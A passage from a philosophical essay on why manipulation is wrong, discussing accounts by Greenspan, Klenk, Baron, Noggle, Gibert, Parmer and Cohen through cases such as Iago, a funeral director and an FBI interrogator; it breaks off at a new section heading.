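Greenspan's 2003 account also concerns power, but it applies more easily to brief encounters. She thinks wrongful manipulation sets up unfair terms of social exchange, rather like price-fixing. The manipulator takes more than his fair share of power over the other person's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view as the claim that the manipulator violates the terms of the relationship, which vary from case to case.

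This would explain why the same tactic can be fair in one setting and wrong in another. Suppose two companies are haggling over a warehouse. One negotiator sighs, closes her folder and reaches for her coat, although she badly wants the building. The other expects this sort of thing and has probably done it himself. But suppose two friends are deciding how to split the rent on a flat, and one of them puts on the same act. Her friend thinks they are trying to work out what is fair and takes the sigh for real distress, so he has a complaint that the rival negotiator doesn't.

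Greenspan's view also deals well with open pressure, which is a problem for most of the other explanations. She describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a favour, because he could have assigned a worse one. In a version that one of her students reported, employees also had to talk as if they had volunteered. They all knew what was going on, but the boss had made it a condition of the job that nobody could say so, which made his terms harder to challenge. Her view also covers the parent who asked the children about camping, and so took more than a fair share of control over a joint decision.

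In another of her cases, a department wants to deny a woman tenure without being seen to criticise her, so it puts a colleague with a reputation for high standards in charge of the committee. The colleague knows why the department chose her, is proud of her standards and agrees that the candidate should be denied tenure. She may still resent serving as a front for the others. Since she has made no mistake and supports the decision, her resentment is hard to explain except by how the others have shared out the responsibility.

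However, some relationships have bad terms. In a marriage where both people have always expected the husband to get his way by sulking, his sulking violates nothing they have agreed to. If wrongful manipulation meant only breaking accepted terms, he would do nothing wrong. Greenspan can avoid this result because she asks whether the terms are *fair*, which is a more demanding test than the encyclopedia's summary suggests. But what makes terms fair between spouses may depend on respect or autonomy. She partly accepts this, since she thinks unfair terms undermine the trust that reasoning people place in each other.

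The man at the station also fits Greenspan's view. She discusses Annette Baier's example of trusting a stranger among the library shelves not to attack us, and thinks that even strangers have terms once they start dealing with each other. When someone asks for help, one of those terms is presumably that he needs it.

### Injustice without a manipulator

Greenspan allows that people can manipulate without realising it. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) goes further and looks for an account of *being manipulated* that requires no manipulator. Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the right way.

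Othello is manipulated because he acts on the wrong Iago did him, and he would not be if a bad dream had made him jealous. Klenk also imagines that Iago turns out to be a cyborg. This might change whom we blame, but it doesn't seem to change what happened to Othello. If so, a recommendation system with no intentions could leave its users manipulated, provided it contributed to an injustice against them. Klenk suggests, for example, that people may be entitled to the truth and that such systems can make them more likely to believe falsehoods.

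The words "in the right way" are important because injustice can lead to an attitude without being essential to explaining it. In an example Klenk takes from David Enoch, kidnappers hold a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing except a piano, and she comes to love playing it. The kidnapping led to her passion, but Klenk thinks she would have developed it in similar circumstances without injustice, such as being trapped there by snow. He contrasts her with Vasanti, an Indian woman described by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. After years in an abusive marriage, Vasanti thought abuse was a normal part of a woman's life. The injustice seems essential to explaining her belief, so Klenk counts her as manipulated, even if no one set out to make her believe it.

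This identifies something troubling about Vasanti's situation, but the definition seems too broad. When a robber threatens you, an injustice explains why you hand over your wallet, yet Klenk treats coercion as a different kind of influence. He also discusses bridges built so low that some groups could not get to the beach, and concludes that the architecture manipulated them. It seems more natural to say that the bridges kept them out, since they might have known exactly why they couldn't get there.

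The proposal also doesn't explain why manipulation is wrong. Klenk identifies the injustice to Othello as Iago's manipulative influence, which on his view was careless about giving Othello good reasons. We still need to know why Othello was entitled to better. If the answer is that Iago owed him truth or respect, then that duty explains the wrong, and calling it an injustice only identifies it as a wrong.

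Klenk says that whenever we are prepared to call someone manipulated, we will find some injustice, however small. That makes the claim hard to test. He does apply it to a chess player who feints an attack on one side of the board, and he denies that this manipulates the opponent, because the rules of chess don't require players to care about each other's reasons. Greenspan could say much the same about the negotiator's coat.

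### When the weak manipulate

Domination does not seem to be the only thing that makes manipulation wrong, because people without power can wrong those who have it by manipulating them. Suppose a prisoner spends months winning a new officer's sympathy, then persuades her to bring him a phone, and she loses her job. He wronged her even though she had power over him. A republican could reply that he was able to blackmail her after the first favour. That is true, but he was already wronging her before then.

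Greenspan mentions cases that look quite different, in which people get a boss to do something he would refuse to consider if he knew it was their idea. For example, an assistant whose boss rejects every suggestion she makes might leave the relevant figures on his desk until he thinks of the plan himself. Greenspan calls manipulation "compensatory" when it makes up for existing unfairness, and she thinks the target's complaint is then much weaker. That seems right, since the boss can't reasonably insist on openness after making it useless. Greenspan notes that people have often recommended manipulation to women for the same reason, when women could not get what they wanted by acting openly.

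Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, suggests that manipulation may be a normal response to imprisonment and "a low-key way of fighting back". This gives staff a reason not to treat every manipulative prisoner as disordered, but it doesn't show that the manipulation is permissible. If a man's sentence is just, being locked up doesn't by itself make the terms he lives under unfair. He has a better case for manipulation if officers ignore his written requests for a visit he is entitled to, and he flatters one of them to get it.

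Children also have little power, and the encyclopedia suggests that they often manipulate because nothing else works as well. But parents are usually entitled to the final say about a phone, so a teenager who nags for one isn't correcting an injustice. A four-year-old who cries on purpose to get a biscuit probably doesn't understand what is wrong with it, which excuses the child. The assistant arguably did nothing wrong that would need excusing.

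Even a real injustice doesn't permit manipulating just anyone. If the assistant made a junior colleague feel guilty so that he would do her filing, her boss's treatment of her would not justify it. Greenspan also warns of what she calls "the tyranny of the weak". For example, a student may provoke a teacher in front of a sympathetic class, so that the teacher must either put up with the abuse or look like a bully.

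### Dismissing other people's choices

People with little power may also be called manipulated when others dislike their choices. In 2015 the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller published *Phishing for Phools*, a book about how businesses exploit customers' weaknesses. Sarah Skwire objected in *Cinnabon, Caskets, Catfood, and the Tyranny of Experts*, on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, that the book showed "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than Akerlof and Shiller. One of the book's examples is a funeral director who arranges his caskets so that customers will choose an expensive one lined with quilted velvet, which Skwire suspected the two economists simply found tacky.

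She compared them with people who had criticised London's working poor a century earlier for spending up to a tenth of the household budget on funeral insurance. Maude Pember Reeves defended these families in 1913, pointing out that they were likely to lose at least one child and that a pauper's funeral showed little respect for the dead. Someone who didn't know this could easily have concluded that a clever insurance salesman had tricked the families.

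Akerlof and Shiller expected to be called condescending. According to The New York Review of Books, they answer that people make many bad decisions, with results that nobody could possibly want. That answer is fair for a financial crisis, but not for a velvet lining, which some people do want.

Skwire's warning applies particularly to Klenk's proposal. Poor people have often suffered injustice, so it is easy to find an injustice behind almost anything they choose. Klenk can reply that his test concerns how a preference arose, not whether we approve of it. But we are more likely to look into the history of a preference if we already dislike it. A grieving mother may have wanted the velvet before she came to the funeral director. To find out whether he manipulated her, we would do better to ask whether he hid the cheaper caskets or made her ashamed to ask for one.

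## Does the wrong lie in the manipulator's character or attitude?

A funeral director can make a grieving mother ashamed to ask for a cheap casket without planning to shame her. He may want the sale and not much care how he gets it. Some philosophers think manipulation is wrong because of an attitude like his, or the kind of character that goes with it. If so, we should look more at the director than at what happened to the mother's decision.

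### A vice and its opposite

Marcia Baron (2003), in *Manipulativeness*, writes about manipulativeness as a character trait rather than about single acts of manipulation. She borrows Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. The virtue here concerns how much we try to influence other people, how and when we do it, and for what purposes. A manipulative person goes too far, while someone with the opposite vice holds back when he shouldn't, for example by keeping useful advice to himself or letting a drunk friend drive home without trying to stop her.

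The opposite vice matters because people who dislike manipulation might conclude that it is safest to leave others alone. Irving would not have been admirable if he had watched Tonya go back to her abusive partner and said nothing because he thought it was none of his business.

Baron's account also covers trickery and pressure equally well, since the liar and the sulker both go wrong in how they try to influence people. But so do the mugger and the bore who won't stop giving you good arguments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and neither seems manipulative. Baron could reply that the bore argues too much while the manipulator uses the wrong methods. That seems right, but we still need to know which methods are wrong and why, and we can't work that out from the idea of a mean.

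It is also unclear how a character trait could explain why a single act is wrong. Suppose Irving's guilt trip was the only one he ever gave. He would not be a manipulative person, but Tonya's complaint would be just as strong. One could reply that he acted as a manipulative person would. But manipulativeness may be a vice largely because of what manipulative people do to their targets, just as cruelty is a vice largely because of what cruel people do to their victims. If so, the vice can't explain why the act wrongs the target, because that wrong is part of what makes the trait a vice.

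Greenspan calls underhandedness a personal vice but thinks that ethics concerns more than the qualities of individuals. For example, the members of the department that used a colleague as a front to deny someone tenure may all be fairly straightforward people who went along with a convenient suggestion at a meeting.

### Recklessness and carelessness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron argued in 2014 that you have the state of mind that manipulation requires if you aim to get someone to do what you want and are reckless about how you do it, even if you are unaware that you have this aim.

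Michael Klenk has developed a similar idea in more detail. In Klenk's *Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), a person acts manipulatively if and only if both of these are true:

- He aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by using a certain method.
- He disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition concerns the method of influence rather than its result. Suppose a father tells his three-year-old that the car won't start until she has fastened her seat belt. He knows there are excellent reasons to wear it, but he didn't choose the story to show her those reasons, so he counts as manipulating her. Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible with young children.

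Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar wants you to believe something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Similarly, Klenk's manipulator doesn't care whether you see your reasons. Klenk earlier called this attitude "careless", which caused some confusion because many manipulators plan very carefully. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, therefore calls it "indifference" instead.

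### Does a manipulator try to lead people astray?

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle requires more than indifference. He holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions worse than they ought to be. Klenk objects in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that many manipulators have no such aim. In one of his examples, a politician makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents. They respond angrily, as he hoped, and their anger puts off undecided voters. The politician has manipulated his opponents, even though their anger is reasonable.

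In another example, a school cafeteria manager arranges the food so that pupils choose the healthy dishes. Klenk thinks this is manipulative, but he doesn't think the manager is trying to make the pupils choose for bad reasons. The manager wants them to eat well, and any fault in how they choose is a side effect.

Noggle has a fairly good reply to the second example. A burglar who smashes a window to get in breaks it on purpose, even though he doesn't want broken glass for its own sake. Similarly, the manager's plan depends on pupils taking whatever is in front of them. If that is a faulty way to choose, he intends the fault as a means. The politician is a harder case, though Noggle might say that the politician's real targets are the undecided voters, who think worse of other people for having a justified reaction.

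Cases of pressure are a problem for Klenk's own account. He describes Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. Klenk says Mark simply chose a method that works. But the threat works by giving Carola a very strong reason to eat, and Mark has to make sure she sees it, so he doesn't seem indifferent to whether his method reveals a reason.

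Klenk answers that Mark cares about this only because it gets the lunch eaten, while a genuine persuader wants the other person to act on her reasons for its own sake. This sets a high standard. A plumber may explain why your pipe needs replacing mainly to get the work. If he would have misled you had that been more likely to succeed, he manipulates you on Klenk's view, even if everything he says is true and useful.

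Klenk accepts that a great many sales will count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he says it is wrong when the situation calls for persuasion, as it increasingly does as a child grows up. So we can use indifference only to identify which acts are manipulative. To judge which of those are wrong, we also need to know when people owe each other persuasion, and why.

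### Joan's presents

Kate Manne's story of Joan, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tests how much a manipulator has to intend. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she thinks, don't pay her enough attention, and the presents make them feel guilty. As Manne tells it, it is plausible both that Joan is trying to make them feel guilty and that she doesn't consciously intend to.

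If manipulation requires a conscious intention to lead someone astray, Joan isn't manipulating anyone. Philosophers who accept this would have to say the same about many young children, who can be manipulative before they can form such a complicated plan, and about adults who manipulate out of habit. Baron's account fits Joan better, because Joan wants her relatives' attention and is reckless about how she gets it.

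Joan must have some aim, however, or we couldn't distinguish her from a generous aunt whose presents happen to embarrass a neglectful nephew. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would disappoint them. Suppose the nephew loves his new watch, thanks his aunt warmly and still doesn't visit. A generous aunt would be glad that he likes the watch, while Joan would probably feel that she had wasted her money. This suggests that she wanted something else from the present, even if she would sincerely deny it. (Klenk, in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), requires only that the influence is no accident, which he thinks can be true of systems that intend nothing.)

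Manne goes further and suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. For example, a mother may resolve not to make her son feel bad about missing Christmas, then hear herself telling him not to worry because they can always buy a smaller turkey. He might reasonably object to the remark, but he would blame her more if she had rehearsed it. Similarly, if a niece explains to Joan how her presents are affecting the family, Joan will have less of an excuse for the next one. Conscious intention seems to affect how much we should blame a manipulator more than it affects whether she manipulated anyone.

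### Whose standards count?

Philosophers who think manipulators lead people astray also disagree about which standards determine what counts as astray. Noggle thinks the manipulator's own standards do, while Jason Hanna thinks the correct standards do, whatever the manipulator believes.

Klenk quotes an example from Anne Barnhill that shows the difference. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she *ought* to. Janice cancels the trip.

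By his own standards, Mike has only made his daughter feel what she should have felt already, so on Noggle's view he hasn't manipulated her. On Hanna's view he has, if her guilt really is excessive. Hanna's verdict seems more natural, because on Noggle's view a father with absurd ideas about what his children owe him could never manipulate them by making them feel guilty.

But the correct standards give odd results when the manipulator is mistaken about the facts. Suppose a man wants his neighbour's land, so he tells her that her well is contaminated. He believes the water is safe, but it is contaminated. The neighbour's new belief is true and she is right to be frightened, so her belief and her fear both meet the correct standards. Yet the man was surely trying to manipulate her, just as he was lying even though what he said was true.

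Klenk describes a less obvious case. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden and thinks people should believe only what their own information supports. But all the information Bart is willing to trust supports Donald Trump, so Kelly appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party. Suppose there is plenty of evidence for Biden, though Bart can't appreciate it. By Kelly's standards, Bart has now formed a belief he shouldn't have, but Klenk isn't sure Kelly manipulated him. Others may be more confident that she did, since the donkeys have nothing to do with whether Biden would be a good president.

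According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill thinks that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point. They may be asking two different questions. One is how bad the manipulator is, which his own standards help us judge, so the man who lied about the well is just as bad as if the water had been clean. The other is whether the target was wronged. The correct standards help us judge that, so Janice can complain about her guilt even if Mike was sincere.

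Klenk's account seems to avoid the dispute, because an indifferent manipulator needn't have any standards in mind. But Mike could say that his fear *was* a reason for Janice to stay at home, and that he was revealing it to her. The best evidence against him is that he kept mentioning the fear. Janice knew about it after the first time, so he probably repeated it because it made her feel guilty.

### When manipulation fails

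Suppose a car salesman tells a customer to imagine what his colleagues will think of him in the car. The customer recognises the appeal to his pride and ignores it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, so on their view the salesman tried to manipulate the customer but failed. Klenk objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, whether the salesman acted manipulatively depends on how alert the customer is. Klenk also worries that this view would encourage governments to teach the public to spot tricks when they should be restraining the people who use them.

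Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can reply that the attempt may still be wrong, but they need to explain why. Accounts based on the manipulator's attitude can easily explain it, because the salesman's aim and his disregard for the customer's reasons would have been the same if the trick had worked. Accounts based on harm or damaged autonomy have to appeal to the harm or damage he might have caused.

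If the wrong lies in the manipulator's attitude, whether the manipulation succeeds seems to make no difference to how wrong it is. Suppose the salesman tries the same line on another customer, who buys a more expensive car than he can afford, and leaves it in a voicemail for a third, who deletes the message unheard. The salesman's attitude is the same each time. But the customer who bought the car has much more to complain about than the one who deleted the voicemail, and the salesman's attitude can't explain the difference.

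### Why the target has a complaint

If Iago's manipulation is wrong because of his character, it is hard to explain why Othello has a complaint against Iago that others don't have, since anyone, including the audience, can criticize Iago's vices.

Indifference does better because it can be directed at a particular person. In a passage that Gunnemyr and Touborg quote, the philosopher P. F. Strawson wrote that attitudes such as resentment are "essentially reactions to the quality of others' wills towards us". He included indifference as well as ill will. So the grieving mother can resent the funeral director's indifference in a way that a bystander can't, because he was indifferent to her.

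However, people are indifferent to us all the time without wronging us. A stranger on the bus probably doesn't care whether you see your reasons to give up smoking, and you have no complaint about that. The funeral director is different because he is trying to influence the mother's decision, and plausibly, anyone who does this owes her some concern for her reasons. If so, she can complain that he didn't give her the concern he owed her. But to explain why he owed it to her, we probably have to appeal to the respect due to people who can make up their own minds.

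## Is manipulation always wrong?

If everyone who tries to influence another person owes that person some concern for their reasons, then an interrogator owes it even to a terrorist. Suppose Irving, the FBI interrogator in the earlier example, pretends to Tonya that a rival group has claimed the bomb she hid in a city, and she is so anxious to get the credit that she tells him where it is. Hardly anyone would blame him, but philosophers disagree about whether anything counted against what he did and, if so, what remains of that objection once the city is safe.

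### The bomber and her brother

On the absolute view, even saving the lives in the city can't justify Irving's manipulation of Tonya. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this view to Kant's notorious position that lying is always wrong, and finds it just as unappealing. On the pro tanto view, Irving acted rightly but has something to regret. The encyclopedia suggests that Tonya's evil intention, as well as the lives he saved, might help to outweigh the wrong. On the prima facie view, if the bomb cancelled the presumption that manipulation is wrong, Irving did nothing wrong and has nothing to regret.

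One way to look for a remainder is to ask what Irving owes Tonya afterwards. It would be absurd for him to apologise. Gibert makes a similar point about a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. According to Parmer's unpublished reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024), Gibert thinks nobody owes the hostage taker an apology or reparations, which she takes as a sign that manipulating him was not even presumptively wrong. Parmer answers that the police don't owe him an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is certainly wrong in most circumstances. By taking hostages, he forfeited his claim not to be locked up, and he may also have forfeited a claim not to be manipulated.

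Gibert asks why he would forfeit that particular claim, rather than just a claim not to have his plans thwarted. But, as Parmer says, one could ask the same about his arrest, since prison does much more than thwart his plans.

The case is different when the target is innocent. Suppose Tonya won't talk, but her brother Sam knows where she rents a garage. He knows nothing about the bomb, and he distrusts the FBI so much that he wouldn't believe the truth. Irving tells him that Tonya is ill and her medicine is in the garage, and Sam panics and gives him the address. Irving was right to do this too. But Sam has done nothing to forfeit a claim against Irving, who plausibly owes him an explanation and an apology.

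Marcia Baron's combined view lets us say that the presumption against manipulation no longer applied to Tonya, but that Irving did Sam a real wrong, which the danger from the bomb outweighed. Parmer draws the same distinction between exemptions, which cancel an objection, and exceptions, which outweigh it. Someone who thinks that, even with Tonya, Irving should have chosen an honest method if one was equally quick will say that he wronged her a little too.

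The combined view doesn't explain what cancels the presumption. Tonya's own wrongdoing might cancel it in her case, but wrongdoing can't be what excuses a playwright who makes the audience cry.

### Gibert's argument

Gibert doubts that there is anything to cancel. She argues against what she calls Reasoning Views, which hold that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to the manipulated person's reasoning. Some of these views object to non-rational influence. Gibert replies that nobody has drawn a convincing line between rational and non-rational influence, and that this objection would condemn far too much. Parmer agrees with her about that.

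Her main argument is against the more promising idea that manipulation is wrong because it makes people reason *worse*. It runs roughly as follows.

1. If that is what makes manipulation wrong, then it is at least presumptively wrong to influence people in ways that make their reasoning worse.
2. Some manipulators make their targets' reasoning worse without doing them substantial harm or infringing any other right they have.
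3. These manipulators do nothing wrong, not even presumptively.
4. So making someone's reasoning worse is not what makes manipulation wrong.
5. When manipulation in similar settings *is* wrong, the manipulator infringes some other right.
6. So the best explanation of the wrong is that he infringes that right.

Gibert's argument depends heavily on her cases. In one, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties. After he has seen what a suit costs, a tie looks cheap, and he pays more for it than if he had started with the ties. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that the opponent will take foolish risks. In a third, a lawyer looks for an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man, because the jury will warm to him. Gibert thinks none of these people wrongs anybody.

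In her fifth step, Gibert compares two ways of unsettling a man in a business negotiation. One negotiator plays to his ego. Another brings up sensitive information about him to make him too ashamed to bargain well. Both make his reasoning worse, but Gibert thinks only the second wrongs him. The pair is well chosen because the setting and the aim are the same, and the obvious difference is that the second negotiator invades his privacy.

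Gibert's Reductive View holds that manipulation is wrong if, only if and because the manipulator infringes someone's other rights against interference by influencing her practical reasoning in some way other than giving her additional reasons. On this view, there is no separate right against manipulation. Gibert thinks we could then stop arguing about what manipulation is and ask directly which kinds of interference people have a right against. Parmer doubts that arguments about rights are any easier to settle.

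He also points out that her cases count against more than the Reasoning Views. If failing to respect someone as an equal is always presumptively wrong, and the saleswoman does nothing even presumptively wrong, then not all manipulators fail to respect their targets as equals. Someone who judges each act by the pleasure and pain it causes can accept her cases. Greenspan probably can too, because she thinks manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship, and people who negotiate for a living expect some flattery.

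### Replies to Gibert

Parmer doubts that the cases are as innocent as Gibert thinks. Some writers on negotiation hold that the two sides should look for a deal that suits them both, without bluffing or misleading each other. One of them, Jonathan Cohen, discusses negotiators who do the other side a small favour before bargaining so that it will feel indebted. American judges can exclude relevant evidence that might mislead a jury, and the American Bar Association requires lawyers to show "candor" in court. Referees can penalise American footballers for unsportsmanlike conduct and rugby players for faking an injury. Gibert says nobody could sanction a chess player who picks her teeth to put her opponent off, but Parmer replies that the opponent could still accuse her of not playing fair.

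This shows that people object to some manipulation in courts and in sport, but it doesn't quite apply to Gibert's examples. The rules Parmer cites don't require a lawyer to choose a dull expert over a charming one, and someone who wants referees to punish faked injuries may still think taunting is part of basketball. The chess player is probably Parmer's strongest case, perhaps because picking one's teeth has so little to do with chess.

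Parmer can make his other reply without disputing the cases. Knocking people out is wrong by default (Parmer's term for roughly what others call prima facie wrong), but the conventions of boxing exempt the boxer. Conventions could likewise exempt manipulation in other contests, especially when those conventions serve some common good. In basketball, that good might be the pleasure of the game.

Some defenders of adversarial trials argue that lawyers should be free to keep quiet about damaging evidence they discover, because lawyers who had to disclose it would have less reason to investigate, and the court might end up knowing less. Parmer doesn't endorse this argument, but it shows how someone might justify a convention that permits conduct we would otherwise object to.

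The reply works well for the basketball player, who arguably agreed to some taunting by joining the game. It works less well for the jury. The lawyers are competing with each other, but the jurors whom the charming witness is supposed to sway aren't competing with anyone. Parmer would treat the saleswoman like a negotiator, but a man looking for a tie may not realise he is in a negotiation. In both cases it might be better to admit that the manipulator does something slightly wrong. The customer might well feel a bit cheated if he learned why he had seen the suits first.

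Gibert objects to the appeal to conventions. If a negotiator gave up his claim against having his reasoning made worse, she says, then *any* way of making it worse would be legitimate, including shaming him about his past. Parmer replies that someone who lets you into her house hasn't given you permission to destroy her property. Likewise, the negotiator has given up his complaint about manipulation but kept his complaint about privacy. That seems right, so Parmer and Gibert can give the same explanation of why shaming him is wrong. They disagree about whether he would have a further complaint if he and the person shaming him weren't negotiating.

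A case with no contest and no other right obviously at stake would help here. Suppose a man wants a lift to the airport and knows that his sister-in-law is proud of her driving. At lunch he tells her, truthfully, that she is the best driver in the family, mentions his flight and waits for her to offer. She does, and later she is annoyed to find out why he complimented her. Parmer can say that she has a small complaint about manipulation and that no convention cancels it. Gibert could say that she has no complaint, or that he misled her about why he was being nice.

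Gibert appeals to a right of this kind in an example of her own. Molly and her friend Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested and go out with Molly instead. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert assumes this right without any general theory of which rights against interference we have, while denying a very similar right against manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says Gibert must show that all clearly wrongful manipulation violates some right, and that we have independent reason to believe in the rights she uses.

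Many people who have never thought about manipulation believe in a right not to be misled, so Gibert didn't invent it to save her theory. The harder problem is that this right seems to cover some of the cases she calls innocent. The expert's charm could easily mislead jurors about how reliable he is. She might answer that the lawyer never implied anything false, whereas Molly implied that Tom had no chance with Sue. But a poker player who raises confidently on a weak hand also implies something false, and we don't think he wrongs anybody. Gibert would presumably have to explain this by saying that poker suspends the right not to be misled, which is very close to what Parmer says about manipulation.

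Parmer also thinks Gibert needs to explain why so many people complain about manipulation as such. If she is right, their complaint is always either about something else or baseless. This may be a smaller problem than he suggests. "He poisoned me" is a good complaint, even if poisoning is wrong only because it infringes people's right not to be killed or injured. "He manipulated me" could likewise describe how someone infringed a right. But the sister-in-law could complain in this way only if the compliment infringed some right of hers.

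The other main reply to Gibert is Renzo's "Manipulation and Practical Agency" (2025), which defends the connection between manipulation and impaired reasoning. On Renzo's account, a manipulator exploits someone's ability to respond to reasons to make her fall short. This is more specific than making her reason worse. Noise from a building site may make people in the office next door reason worse, but the builders aren't using their reasoning against them. Gibert's saleswoman, however, relies on her customer to compare prices and arranges for him to compare them badly, so Renzo's account seems to imply that she wrongs him a little. Renzo could accept that fairly easily, though he would probably need something like Parmer's conventions to excuse the basketball player.

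### Manipulation as a social lubricant

Shlomo Cohen rejects the presumption against manipulation for a different reason. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, his 2026 contribution to the debate with Noggle, he begins by arguing that no wrong-making feature is present in every case of manipulation, so manipulation is not pro tanto wrong. Some manipulators deceive people, some exploit them and some fail to respect their autonomy, but he thinks none of these is necessary for manipulation.

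This doesn't establish the conclusion on its own. Every act of manipulation might be wrong for one reason or another even if no single reason applies to all of them, just as every patient on a hospital ward may be ill even if they don't all share an illness. Cohen needs at least one case to which none of the reasons applies.

Cohen begins his 2025 book with an ordinary morning that offers several possible examples of acceptable manipulation. You have set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to get yourself out of bed. Your small daughter won't change out of her pyjamas, so you challenge her to a race and say that winning it will prove her "truly a grown up". This makes you late for a meeting, and you give your colleague a slightly exaggerated account of the delay so that she won't feel disrespected. On the stairs you give your grouchy landlord a big smile to stay on his good side. Cohen counts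 all of this as manipulation. Some of it involves a little deception, but the smile is hard to fault.

Cohen also rejects the view that manipulation is always *bad* to some extent, even when it wrongs nobody. He argues that manipulation is a "social lubricant", which helps people cooperate, overcome their inhibitions and understand each other when rational persuasion would be useless or make things worse. He thinks it is implausible to regard manipulation as bad in itself once we appreciate how much of a good human life depends on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and only seems so because the most extreme examples are bad. He concludes more generally that we can't tell whether a kind of conduct is good or bad without understanding its place in human life.

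However, we can't do without surgery either, and cutting people open is still bad in itself. We would use a pill instead if it worked just as well. To support Cohen's conclusion, we need cases in which people would have no reason to prefer an honest alternative, even if they had one.

Some manipulation does not seem wrong. Suppose a shy guest arrives early for dinner, and his host asks him to chop the onions. She doesn't need help, but she knows he will relax if he has something to do. She could have told him that he looked nervous and that she was giving him a job to calm him down. That would have been more open, but it would probably have made him want to go home. It is hard to see why she should regret what she did.

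Other cases look more like surgery. If you could get your daughter dressed just as quickly by explaining that you were late, you would probably prefer to do that. You might feel slightly uneasy about appealing to the idea of being grown up, especially if you did it every morning.

### How much depends on the word

Cohen's conclusion partly reflects how broadly he uses the word "manipulation". He thinks it has no definition, only clearer and less clear examples, and that calling an influence manipulation involves a metaphor, on which the manipulator operates the other person like a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lists several features that make the metaphor more apt:

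- The manipulator intends to influence someone in this machine-like way.
- He gets into her head.
- He exploits her psychological vulnerabilities.
- He is not open about what he is doing.
- His influence has effects on her that she doesn't want.
- It differs from what we would expect in the situation.

None of these features is necessary, and most come in degrees. Iago has nearly all of them. The host influences her guest's thinking a little and isn't open about the onions, but she does nothing he doesn't want and nothing unusual for a host. Cohen sees no sharp line between cases like Iago's and cases like the host's, or between manipulation and everything else.

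Even so, he doesn't call every non-rational influence manipulation. He says that smiling at a clerk or dressing smartly for a job interview isn't normally manipulative, though his ordinary morning includes smiling at the landlord and choosing clothes to impress potential collaborators. This is consistent, because he thinks the same behaviour can be manipulative under some descriptions and not others. But these examples show how hard it would be to count the innocent cases.

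Some of the features on Cohen's list, such as exploiting someone's vulnerabilities or doing things to her that she doesn't want, are also reasons to object to an act. So the more clearly an act counts as manipulation, the more likely it is to be wrong. Cohen can therefore agree with nearly everyone about Iago, and he disagrees with other philosophers mostly about the milder cases.

Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, accepts that the concept is fuzzy enough to allow Cohen's broad usage, and thinks a morally neutral term suits some purposes. The psychologist David Buss, for example, has used "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence" when studying how people affect each other's behaviour. But Noggle points out that calling someone's conduct manipulative is usually a criticism. A narrower definition may be better if we want a word for disreputable kinds of influence. Even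 on the broad definition, some manipulation is wrong, and we still have to explain why.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "manipulation." Suppose the host had put on quiet music and seated the guest next to her gentlest friend. Cohen counts using non-rational influences to calm someone's insecurities as manipulation. On Noggle's account, she wouldn't be manipulating the guest, because she wouldn't be leading him into a mistake. But neither has to say she did anything wrong. Cohen (2023) warned in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* that people who mean different things by "manipulation" and "deception" risk arguing past each other about the ethics of both.

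The onion case is different because the guest believed that his host wanted help, and she meant him to believe it. Even on Noggle's narrower account, she seems to have manipulated him. Anyone who thinks manipulation is always pro tanto wrong must then find something to regret in what she did, however small. Baron's combined view avoids this if the presumption lapses at dinner parties, as it does in the theatre. But the more kindnesses and tactful exaggerations we exempt this way, the less it matters whether the presumption often lapses, as Baron says, or never existed, as Cohen says.

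A narrower definition helps much less against Gibert. As Parmer says, Gibert's cases count as manipulation on almost any theory. The basketball player *wants* her opponent to make a mistake, so Noggle can't easily deny that she manipulates him. Those who think manipulation is presumptively wrong must therefore either say that she acts a little wrongly or explain what cancels the presumption in basketball.

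## Is it wrong to manipulate people for their own good, or at their request?

Unlike a basketball player who taunts an opponent to make him lose, someone who manipulates a friend for the friend's own good isn't acting selfishly, and the friend may well end up better off. Irving, for example, manipulates Tonya to keep her away from her abusive partner. To test the explanations on this case, we need to know how he does it.

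Suppose Tonya had thought for months about leaving her partner, and moved out in March after he broke her wrist. By June she misses him, and she tells Irving that she is going to ring him and ask to come home. Irving reminds her of the wrist, but she says her partner has changed. So Irving tells her that her sister has hardly slept since March and would be heartbroken if Tonya went back. In fact the sister sleeps well and thinks Tonya must decide for herself. Tonya feels so guilty that she doesn't ring, and by autumn she is glad she didn't.

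### The lie about the sister

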